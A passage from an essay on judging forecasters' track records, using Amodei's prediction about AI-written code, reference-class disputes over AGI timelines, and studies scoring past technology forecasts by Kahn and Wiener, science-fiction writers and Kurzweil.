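The AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined that claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It read the prediction as being about Anthropic alone, which it considered charitable. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged code (code accepted into a shared codebase) on a minority of teams, and more like 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away. Redwood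 considered merged code the more natural meaning and scored the prediction as false.

Reading the prediction as being about Anthropic may be less charitable than it seems. One of jessicata's readers argued that AI probably writes the largest share of code at companies doing routine work, with many small variations on familiar patterns, and a smaller share at companies building something new. But the reader acknowledged that Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product and can do so more easily than anyone else.

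Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A footnote explains that the company's leaders had been giving a figure of 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covered only merged lines that the company could trace to Claude. The lower figure was also conservative, because the tracing had gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people.

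In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its stock market filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports the same figure from the amended filing of 2 November. Anthropic also warned in that filing that its data on the pace of development arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only afterwards. Even an insider may therefore not know at the deadline whether a prediction of this kind has come true.

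The industry as a whole was much further behind. DX, a company that measures software developers' productivity, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written. The average for the first quarter of 2026 was about 30%, roughly the same as in the previous quarter. These are developers' own estimates, but they would have to be extremely inaccurate for the true figure to be 90%.

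AI's share of new code also doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the prediction a year after Amodei made it. The blog had saved the date expecting the prediction to look laughable, but concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines or more. It still considered the prediction misleading, because much of this code was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If people write 100 lines, as before, and AI adds 1,000 more, AI's share is 91% even though it has replaced none of the human lines.

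Anthropic's figures are consistent with some of this. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024, so the 80% figure alone doesn't establish that engineers were writing less than before. They probably were, because some of the remainder was automatic and Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code more than typing it.

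Readers could reasonably score the prediction differently depending on whether they took it as a warning about programmers' jobs or a claim about lines of code. Redwood Research wrote its own detailed definition, which included extra code if employees might have written that sort of thing, but left out synthetic training data and most one-off scripts. This made its verdict easy to check, but it chose the definition after the deadline, and its author had expected the prediction to fail. It is best to settle such details when the speaker makes the prediction, and Redwood Research asks AI companies for more short-term predictions with clear criteria.

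### How late, as well as how often

In the example of the five executives, the one who said 2029 was off by one year and counts as a miss, while the one who said 2035 was off by five years and counts as a hit. A prediction of 2100 would also count as a hit. A miss rate measures only whether the technology arrived by the predicted date, so executives can lower theirs by naming dates too late to be useful.

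The technology arrived 4, 3 and 1 years after the first three dates, and 1 and 5 years before the other two, an average slip of about five months. By this measure the group was almost unbiased, even though 60% of its predictions missed. If executives name the date by which they think a technology has a 50% chance of arriving, about half their predictions should miss even if they are excellent forecasters. A 50% miss rate in such predictions is therefore not evidence of optimism.

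Miss rate and average slip can also rank people in opposite orders. One executive might be a month late on all five predicted dates, while another is on time for four and 20 years late for the fifth. The first has a miss rate of 100% and an average slip of one month, compared with 20% and four years for the second. An investor who had backed all five projects would probably prefer the first executive.

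Because Amodei's is a single prediction, its miss rate can only be zero or 100%, but its slip (how late it is) depends heavily on what "the code" means.

| Meaning of "the code" | Result after six months | Slip beyond six months |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | Miss | About 9 to 12 months, if the May and September 2026 figures are comparable |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Close, perhaps a hit | Possibly none |
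| Merged code across the industry | Miss | At least 6 months as of March 2026 |

The estimate in the first row assumes that the share of merged code passed 90% between June and September 2026. If the figure in the stock market filing also included scripts, merged code may have passed 90% later. The slip in the last row is censored, and a survival analysis would include it as "more than six months" instead of leaving it out.

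On the first reading, the predicted wait was at most six months, but the actual wait was 15 to 18. Redwood Research had estimated 9 to 15 months in all, so the critics were slightly too optimistic as well. Todd's rule of thumb is to assume six to eighteen months when a company leader says "six months", which would just about have covered the actual wait. Readers can apply a correction like this to the next prediction, but they wouldn't know how much time to add if they knew only that the last one missed.

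A slip of nine months matters more for a six-month prediction than for a twenty-year one, so it can help to divide the actual wait by the predicted wait. The actual wait was 2.5 to 3 times Amodei's longest predicted wait. Simon predicted a ten-year wait for a computer chess champion, and it took forty years, four times as long. Simon's slip was about thirty times as long as Amodei's, but their proportional errors are fairly close.

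Forecasts can also be scored by the probabilities they assign. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to imply a middle estimate of 4.5 months and a chance of about 65% that the event would happen within six. On that reading, Amodei gave a 35% chance to a miss, which is what Redwood thinks happened. A common way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome and take the base-2 logarithm, which gives the better forecaster's lead in bits. Someone who had put the chance of a miss at 80% would lead Amodei by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. A forecaster who had said 99% would lead one who had said 1% by 6.6 bits. On this measure Amodei's error was fairly small, but only because Redwood read so much doubt into the words "I think".

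### Repeated predictions

Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk said fully self-driving cars were about a year away. Someone compiling a track record could count this as about ten misses or as one technology that was late.

Suppose someone says once a year for ten years that a technology will arrive within a year, and it arrives at the end of the tenth. That person has nine misses and one hit. Someone who said the same thing every month would have 108 misses and 12 hits. The miss rate is 90% in both cases, and both records describe the same ten-year wait, although the second appears to contain twelve times as much evidence.

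Statisticians deal with this by estimating an effective sample size, the number of independent predictions that would provide as much information as the ones in the collection. If there are n statements in total, k about each technology, and the outcomes of any two statements about the same technology have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the outcome of one statement has variance v, the average of n independent outcomes has variance v/n. When each outcome has correlation r with the k − 1 others about the same technology, the variance of the average becomes (v/n) × (1 + (k − 1)r). Dividing n by 1 + (k − 1)r gives the number of independent statements whose average would have the same variance.

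For example, if 60 statements cover six technologies, with ten statements about each, and r is 0.5, the effective sample size is 60/5.5, or about 11. If r is 1, all the statements about a technology succeed or fail together, and the effective sample size is 6. With a miss rate of 80%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points for an effective sample size of 11, compared with about 5 points for 60 independent statements.

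Collecting more quotations about the same six technologies hardly helps. If r is 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 12, even with a thousand statements about each technology. Spreading the 60 statements over twelve technologies, with five about each, would raise it to 20.

Having uneven numbers of statements per technology makes the problem worse. Suppose 35 of the 60 statements are about self-driving cars and 5 are about each of the other five technologies. The overall miss rate then depends mainly on the statements about cars, and the effective sample size falls to about 5, fewer than the number of technologies. Calculating a miss rate for each technology and then averaging the six rates brings the effective sample size back up to about 10.

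The correlation applies to different people as well as to one person repeating a claim. The executives who named 2026, 2027 and 2029 in the first example all missed because the technology did not arrive until 2030, so their three misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The formula also assumes that the technologies are independent of each other. Six technologies that all depended on better batteries or the same wave of investment would provide less evidence than six independent ones.

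When someone repeats a prediction with a new date, the scorer has to decide which date to count. Marcus regards Musk's August 2026 prediction about AI as the one from April 2024 with a later date, and on that view the delay should be measured from the earlier deadline, the end of 2025. But an executive who moves a date from 2028 to 2031 may be responding to new evidence, as a good forecaster should. Scoring only the first date ignores such updates, while scoring only the last rewards people for correcting themselves just before the deadline. A compromise is to record the date each executive stood by on 1 January of every year, and to count the whole series as one case when working out how much evidence there is.

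## How the choice of comparison technologies changes the answer

Even after collecting every prediction about driverless cars and scoring each one fairly, a researcher still has to decide whether driverless cars are a good guide to AGI. The logician John Venn showed why such decisions are hard in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), using invented medical statistics. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct, but a doctor would advise Smith to stay at home based on the first and to go based on the second.

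The doctors could look for figures on English people with tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But people can narrow a class in many ways, and it soon runs out of members. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, tries to estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member.

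The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this reference class problem affects every account of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Someone who takes that view still has to decide which statistics should guide the belief. The rules of probability can give Smith's chances as an Englishman or as a tuberculosis patient, but they don't determine which figure he should act on.

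### Several answers for one executive

Suppose the head of an AI company says at the end of 2026 that AGI is three years away. Readers could compare this forecast with the dates that builders of other hard technologies predicted, with past predictions of AGI, or with extrapolations of steady trends. All three comparisons are defensible, and people have used each of them in the past two years.

Sceptics usually choose one of the first two. As an example of a builder's predicted date, they often cite Musk's forecasts for driverless cars. In online debates in 2025, some sceptics pointed out that nobody relies on tobacco executives to judge whether smoking is safe. Others replied that AI executives are predicting what their products will be able to do, and that it seems reasonable to ask carmakers how fast cars will be in five years. The sceptics answered that carmakers also have reasons to exaggerate.

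The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a source for past predictions of AGI. The first six predictions on its list, made between 1958 and 1988, were all wrong, which the archive's rules make almost inevitable. The first is Simon and Allen Newell's prediction of a computer chess champion, which the archive files under AGI. Another is the *Life* magazine quotation that Minsky said was made up. Someone who left out these two would be using a different comparison class, but could still call it "past predictions of AGI."

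People who expect AGI soon more often point to trends. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models went from being good at grade-school maths to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in three years. Mukunda writes that projecting this trend forward shows why Altman is so optimistic, but disputes the projection, arguing that the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn more.

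To show the size of the disagreement, each row below multiplies the executive's predicted three years by the ratio of actual to predicted wait in one earlier case.

| Earlier case | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait | When AGI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' recent AI forecasts, by Todd's rule of thumb | 1 to 3 | 2029 to 2035 |
| Amodei on AI writing 90% of merged code at Anthropic | 2.5 to 3 | 2034 to 2035 |
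| Simon on a computer chess champion | 4 | 2038 |
| Simon on machines able to do any human work | At least 3.3 so far | Late 2036 or later |
| Musk's first "about a year" for driverless cars, in 2015 | At least 10 | 2056 or later |

The calculation assumes that delays grow in proportion to the predicted wait, which may be wrong, and most rows are single cases rather than whole classes. Even so, someone could defend almost any arrival date from 2029 to the second half of the century by picking a single row.

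Some predictions belong to several classes. In April 2024, Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human. His reason, which Marcus quotes, was that the amount of AI hardware coming online was growing about tenfold every year, if not faster, and that software was improving as well. The prediction was an insider's date, a forecast of something like AGI, and an extrapolation of a trend. Its failure is therefore evidence against extrapolating trends as well as evidence about Musk.

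Even a class as narrow as recent predictions about AI can produce opposite results. AI Forecast Ledger counts four misses out of five, while Todd judges company leaders' predictions more favorably. The ledger's misses include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete, whereas Todd looked only at 18 months when AI was advancing quickly. Todd's class is the better guide if the next few years resemble those months, but that resemblance is part of what the executive's critics dispute.

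### Three technologies out of ten

Suppose builders predicted arrival dates for ten hard technologies, and five arrived late and five on time. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten as examples. Ten of those sets contain only late technologies, ten contain only on-time ones, and the other 100 are mixed. A set chosen at random would be all late about 8% of the time, but someone who knows the outcomes can always choose a set that is all late or all on time, depending on which conclusion they want to support.

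A writer can easily pick three real technologies that make delays look common, or three that make them look rare, but neither set shows how common delays are. A sceptic can cite driverless cars, fusion power and the Hyperloop, a proposed transport system in which pods travel through tubes with most of the air pumped out. An optimist can cite the Moon landing, which met John F. Kennedy's deadline of the end of the 1960s (a goal rather than a forecast); the Human Genome Project, which finished about two years ahead of schedule in 2003; and the Covid-19 vaccines, which reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery.

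Writers can unintentionally cherry-pick a lopsided trio by remembering the most striking one they tried and forgetting the others. If someone tries 20 random trios from the ten technologies, the chance that at least one is all late is 82%.

Requiring more examples limits how far either side can go, as long as both accept the same list of ten.

| Examples each side must cite | Highest possible share late | Lowest possible share late |
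|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 83% | 17% |
| 8 | 63% | 38% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |

Citing five examples instead of three makes no difference, because there are five late technologies to cite. The range narrows only when the advocates have to include cases they would rather leave out. In a real argument, they can also dispute the list of ten, for example by saying that vaccines are medicine and not a comparable technology.

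### Winners and well-known failures

People who think AGI could be near often mention the Wright brothers, who flew in 1903. But nobody in 1900 could have used the Wrights as a reference class, because nobody knew they would succeed. A forecaster at the time could have used the people who were trying to build flying machines. They included Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 from the US War Department and whose aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, and Wilhelm Kress, whose seaplane sank in Austria in 1901. An earlier class would be the members of a society for heavier-than-air flight founded in Paris in 1863, most of whom were dead by the time anyone flew.

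Widening the comparison class from the Wrights to all their rivals removes only some of the hindsight. It gives a better estimate of the chance that a particular team will succeed, but an executive's date for AGI is usually a prediction of when anyone will build it. If the Wrights, Langley and Kress had each predicted in 1900 that somebody would fly by 1905, they would all have been right, because the Wrights flew in 1903. The wider class also still contains only flight, a technology that succeeded. Estimating how often technologies arrive on time would require a list of everything inventors were attempting in 1900, including Nikola Tesla's scheme for sending electricity across the Atlantic without wires, which never worked.

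Gwern's essay *Technology Forecasting* also relies mostly on successes. It argues that critics are too quick to dismiss a technology because one approach looks hopeless. A technology fails only if every approach fails. If ten approaches each have an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89%. Gwern's examples include the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which pursued several methods in parallel, and Thomas Edison, who tried hundreds of light bulb designs. These cases illustrate the logic well but can't show how often trying many approaches is enough. Fusion researchers have tried magnetic confinement in machines of several shapes, as well as lasers, and still have no commercial power station.

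Sceptics can make the opposite calculation. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave ten steps they considered necessary probabilities between 16% and 95%, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the product would be 11%. They answered objections like Gwern's by saying that their steps were general enough to allow for different routes to AGI.

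"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, lists past predictions to show that their judgment can be trusted. Allyn-Feuer had said in 2016 that highly automated self-driving cars would not be on sale or close to it by 2021, and in 2013 that the Hyperloop's proposed design wouldn't work. He had also correctly expected effective Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, so he was not sceptical about everything. He admitted that some of his other predictions had turned out less well, but didn't list them. It is also debatable whether the car prediction was right, since Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

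Driverless cars and fusion are common comparisons partly because their delays are famous. A technology that arrives on schedule soon becomes ordinary, and few people remember the schedule. Someone who asks colleagues to name a hard technology whose builders gave dates will therefore hear mostly about late ones, even if none of the colleagues has a view on AI. Checking the dates more carefully won't correct this bias, because driverless cars and fusion really were late.

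### The dispute over the outside view

Forecasters who take the outside view estimate from how similar cases turned out and set aside the details of the new one. Those who take the inside view reason from those details. The outside view works well for everyday plans. In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

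Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, objects to applying this lesson to AI. He begins with a blogger who had dismissed an intelligence explosion because it belonged to the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly had a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson had instead compared AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each brought much faster growth, and Hanson projected that the next such change would make the economy double every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a comparison, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would have proved wrong anyone who expected things to continue much as before.

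Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI was obviously similar to the origin of life, to farming or to a failed prophecy. He suspects that people often start with a conclusion and then look for a class that supports it. Calling this the "outside view" then hides the reasoning behind the choice and discourages people from questioning it.

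Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for homework because a student's next essay differs no more from the previous ones than those do from each other. This test is useful, but oddly, it can favor a more varied comparison class. A class of only self-driving car projects fails because AGI differs from all of them more than they differ from each other, while a class that includes self-driving cars, fusion, vaccines and flying machines might pass because its members have so little in common. But outcomes in the mixed class would probably vary a great deal, so it would support only a very wide range of dates.

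Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had misdescribed him. He had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, and he thought warning that a type of argument tends to be weak was different from refusing to hear it. He thought they should compare the concepts each relied on, including how well other forecasters had done with them. Yudkowsky did not object, but he still thought Hanson's original post had treated disagreement as a sign of vanity.

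A decade later, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, proposed dropping the term "outside view". He had heard people use it for trend extrapolation, expert surveys, intuitive corrections for bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He estimated that only roughly a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and argued that the others drew their credibility from experiments that had tested something else. He still favours reference classes, but wants people to call them that, and to use the word "analogy" when they have only a few loosely similar cases. By this standard, most comparisons between AGI and fusion are analogies.

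A critical review posted under Kokotajlo's essay argued that people misuse plenty of good concepts, and that asking someone which outside view they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice very sensible but kept his original proposal. Changing the vocabulary may achieve little, because an advocate can call three hand-picked technologies a "reference class" as easily as an "outside view".

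Defenders of the outside view can argue that judging without a stated comparison class may be worse. Stating the class lets others challenge what it leaves out, whereas someone who relies on an overall impression may be drawing on the same few famous cases without noticing. Forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments also had many possible classes for every political event, and the best of them still predicted well.

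Some experimental evidence supports this. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts without help were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed similar past conflicts, and an administrator turned that information into forecasts, of which 46% were right. When the experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of the forecasts were right. Some of that improvement may be because those experts were better forecasters anyway.

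A method that raises accuracy from 32% to 46% is still wrong more than half the time. The experts in this study were predicting a decision and had no obvious reason to prefer one answer. People choosing comparisons for AGI often have a strong preference, so stating a reference class may help them less. The study supports listing comparable cases and using them systematically, but not the claim that any reference class is better than none.

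### Ways to limit the choice

One remedy is to fix a rule for choosing technologies before looking at their outcomes. In the example of ten technologies, picking three at random yields three late ones only 8% of the time. Including all ten is better still, because the result then doesn't depend on which ones are picked.

Anyone who writes a rule today for choosing which technologies to compare with AGI already knows about the delays to driverless cars and fusion. A rule that covers "technologies that must operate safely in the physical world" sounds neutral but is likely to select delayed technologies, and one that covers "technologies that improve with computing power" is likely to do the opposite. It helps to start from a list compiled for another purpose before the outcomes were known, such as a magazine's survey of coming inventions. Whoever writes the rule then has less control over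 which technologies are on the list, although the magazine's editors preferred exciting ones.

Another remedy is to report the result for every defensible class. Someone who calculated the share of late technologies in each of the 120 trios would find 10 trios at 100%, 50 at 67%, 50 at 33% and 10 at zero. The average is 50%, the true figure, and readers could see that an all-late trio was an extreme choice. Psychologists do something similar in a multiverse analysis, where they report how a result changes under every reasonable way of processing their data.

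According to Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's report on "semi-informative priors" applied several reference classes to AI, including ambitious goals in science and technology and notable mathematical conjectures. The resulting estimate can be adjusted for the number of researchers and the amount spent on computation. The choice of class matters a lot. A class that suggests a 1% chance of success each year gives about a 10% chance within ten years, while one that suggests 0.1% a year gives about 1%. Readers learn more from seeing both figures than from seeing either one, or their average.

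But there is no complete list of defensible classes. Manheim remarks that a dozen AI researchers would suggest at least a dozen more. Some of those would overlap, and ten classes that all contain driverless cars would repeat much the same evidence. Reporting many classes is most useful when they agree, because an advocate then can't change the conclusion by switching between them. When they disagree as widely as the rows in the table of AGI dates, the result should be a wide range.

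Forecasters can also keep all the cases but give more weight to those that most resemble the new one. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested this on film revenues and found that it produced better forecasts than regression, the standard statistical method. Lovallo explains in a McKinsey interview, *How to take the ‘outside view’*, that the forecasts relied on ratings of how similar each new film was to 40 others, based only on a poster and a description of one or two lines. The 2012 paper also studied private-equity investments, where a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision-maker already knew.

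Weighting technologies by their similarity to AGI, rather than choosing a few examples, reduces the effect of a judge's bias. Suppose a sceptic rates the ten technologies for similarity and gives the five late ones an average of 6 out of 10 and the five punctual ones an average of 4. The weighted share of late technologies is 30/50, or 60%. An optimist with the opposite bias would get 40%. Both results are much closer to the true 50% than if each judge had picked three examples, which could have produced 100% and 0%. A judge who rated the late technologies 9 and the others 1 would still get 90%, so the ratings should come from people who have no stake in the answer and, if possible, don't know which technologies were late.

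The film forecasters could also check whether their weights worked, because films open every week. One reader of Manheim's essay offered $100 to anyone who could find a general way to weight reference classes, but doubted that anyone would. Manheim doubted that weights were the answer and thought a forecaster first needs to understand what causes the outcome. In one tournament, some of his fellow forecasters modeled asset prices from historical data. He scored far better by using the probabilities implied by options, which are contracts whose value depends on future prices.

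*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem when someone is making many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. If two ways of classifying drivers give different accident rates for the same 50,000 people, an insurer can count those people's accidents after a year and see which rate was closer. A forecaster could do the same with hundreds of technologies, and might learn that software dates slip less than hardware dates. But the classes people use for AGI give different predictions about a single event, and nobody can check those predictions until it happens.

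## What studies of complete sets of predictions found

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list avoids most of the problems of collecting old quotations, because Kahn and Wiener fixed its contents 33 years before the deadline and anyone who scores the whole list has to include the dull successes.

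For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently rate every forecast in a set as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). Muehlhauser (2017) describes the method. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

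About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because the trend toward cheaper and more capable machines was already apparent in 1967.

The averaging rule was fairly strict. If seven judges rated a forecast "Okay" and the eighth rated it "Oops", the average was 2.25 and the forecast failed. The judges differed widely in how many forecasts they accepted, and they agreed least about vague ones, such as a forecast of new techniques for keeping fit.

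Muehlhauser accepted Albright's scores and examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts, which could mean something weaker than expecting 90–95% to come true. But after the list they added 25 "less likely" possibilities, for which they suggested even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83%, so they must have considered each of the main 100 forecasts more likely than that. Only about 45% were accurate, and Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

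### Whether a technology arrives, and when

Forecasts of military technology appear to have done much better. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, an Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army civilian scientists judged the statements within their expertise, giving partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. The average score was 0.76.

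As in Albright's study, information technology was easier to predict. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Judges considered 36 of the 38 informational forecasts at least half right, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

The scoring was lenient in that a technology only had to exist as a tested, working system somewhere in the world. Kott and Perconti did not require armies to have adopted it, because they reasoned that adoption depends on politics and wars. They also left out statements too vague to judge and removed caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will". By an even looser measure, 89% of the forecasts succeeded. This measure required only that the research had advanced and was still attracting investment, so fusion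 power would have passed for decades without a working power plant.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found much lower success rates among about 300 forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of the forecasts for the next ten years were successful, compared with only 14% of those that looked further ahead. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred no more than 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date.

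Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a technology would arrive in 2020. Fye and colleagues would count the prediction as correct only if the technology arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it arrived in 2008, they would count a miss, while Kott and Perconti would count a hit. If it arrived in 2026, the verdicts would be reversed. Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may therefore exist because one study scored when a technology arrived and the other scored whether it had arrived by the deadline. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

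They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to contradict the idea that technologists usually expect things too soon. In a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, one of the team, found the same for forecasts at least ten years ahead. But Mullins measured error as the difference between the predicted and actual dates, which can't be done for events that haven't happened. Suppose that of 100 events, 30 happen before their predicted dates, 30 happen after them and 40 are overdue. The 60 known errors are evenly split, even though 70 of the 100 predicted dates were too early.

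Missing outcomes were a bigger problem in the follow-up. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and reports by the United Nations, and considered 761 specific enough to assess. Although the set was complete when chosen, researchers could verify only 435 of the 761, or 57%, because they lacked time or good enough information. If half of the verified forecasts had succeeded, the success rate for all 761 could have been anywhere from 29% to 71%.

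### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. To test that claim, he looked for people who had thought about technology but weren't famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. He first searched briefly for their predictions to check that they were relevant, but says he didn't try other writers and discard the results.

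Arb Research, a research firm, collected 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and excluded their fiction. Its staff and contractors extracted and scored the predictions. The table shows the results Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Its last column counts every ambiguous case as a miss.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Share right of all |
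|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Most of the predictions in the collection had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The rates therefore reflect what the writers foresaw more than how well they timed it.

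Someone else might also have found different predictions in the same texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked language models to repeat Arb's work on one article by Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. In a representative run, ten predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those received the same score. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, because the model had generally been harsher.

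Asimov did far worse in an older comparison of experts and psychics published by the Center for Inquiry (1997), where none of his predictions counted as even a partial hit. The experts averaged 7.3 predictions each. If Asimov made seven, each with a 44% chance of being right, he would have had less than a 2% chance of getting them all wrong. The predictions or the scoring must have been quite different.

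Luu judged futurists in general much more harshly. Luu looked at the predictions of eight people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and calculated accuracy rates for three. The business author Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The others' predictions were mostly too vague or too far in the future to score, or there were too few of them. Luu did the scoring alone, and Kaku's figure covers only about the first half of one book.

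### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Kurzweil is the only forecaster both Karnofsky and Luu discuss. Karnofsky relied on two earlier projects in which volunteers scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil's record looks very different depending on the predictions included and the scoring rule.

| Kurzweil's predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
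| 147 predictions made since the 1990s, as tallied by his supporters | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Made in 1999 for 2009 | True or weakly true, leaving out undecided cases | About 50% |
| Made in 1999 for 2019 | The same | Just over 25% |
| Made in 1999 for 2019 | Share of all the volunteers' votes that were "true" | 12% |
| 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list | True as written, in Luu's judgment | 7% |
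| Made in 1999 for 2019 | Average vote closest to "true" | 3% |

The three rows for 2019 use the same votes. Luu objects to the 12% because volunteers could skip any prediction, so predictions with more votes had more influence. Averaging the votes for each prediction gives them all equal weight. Only 3 of the 105 averages then round to "true" and 32 to "false", because an average is near either end of the scale only when the volunteers largely agree. The other 70 fall in between, so the 3% doesn't imply a miss rate of 97%.

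Whether Kurzweil's record looks mediocre or terrible therefore depends mostly on the scoring rule. The science-fiction writers' scores seem less sensitive to it. Luu counts near misses as misses, while Karnofsky leaves them out, but counting all 69 ambiguous cases as misses only lowers the three writers' combined rate from 44% to 37%. Luu also complains that Arb marked some statements right that could hardly have been wrong, such as a claim that something "may well" happen. But a stricter judge would have to turn about 125 of the 171 hits into misses to lower the combined rate from 37% to 10%.

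Luu accepts that the three writers would still score significantly higher than the futurists after counting near misses, so the choice of forecasters matters too. Most of the futurists predicted many revolutionary changes at once, whereas many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would not be very exciting. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were about things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. Nobody has scored the three writers by all of Luu's rules, so we can't say exactly how much of the difference comes from each cause.

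Karnofsky and Luu also judge track records by different standards. Karnofsky thinks people should take AI forecasts seriously if they are even as good as Asimov's, which were right on about half of the hard questions. Luu is looking for methods reliable enough to use, and objects to Karnofsky using the success of vague predictions to support confidence in precise ones. A reader who accepts all of the percentages could therefore agree with either of them.

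### Comparison with lists of famous errors

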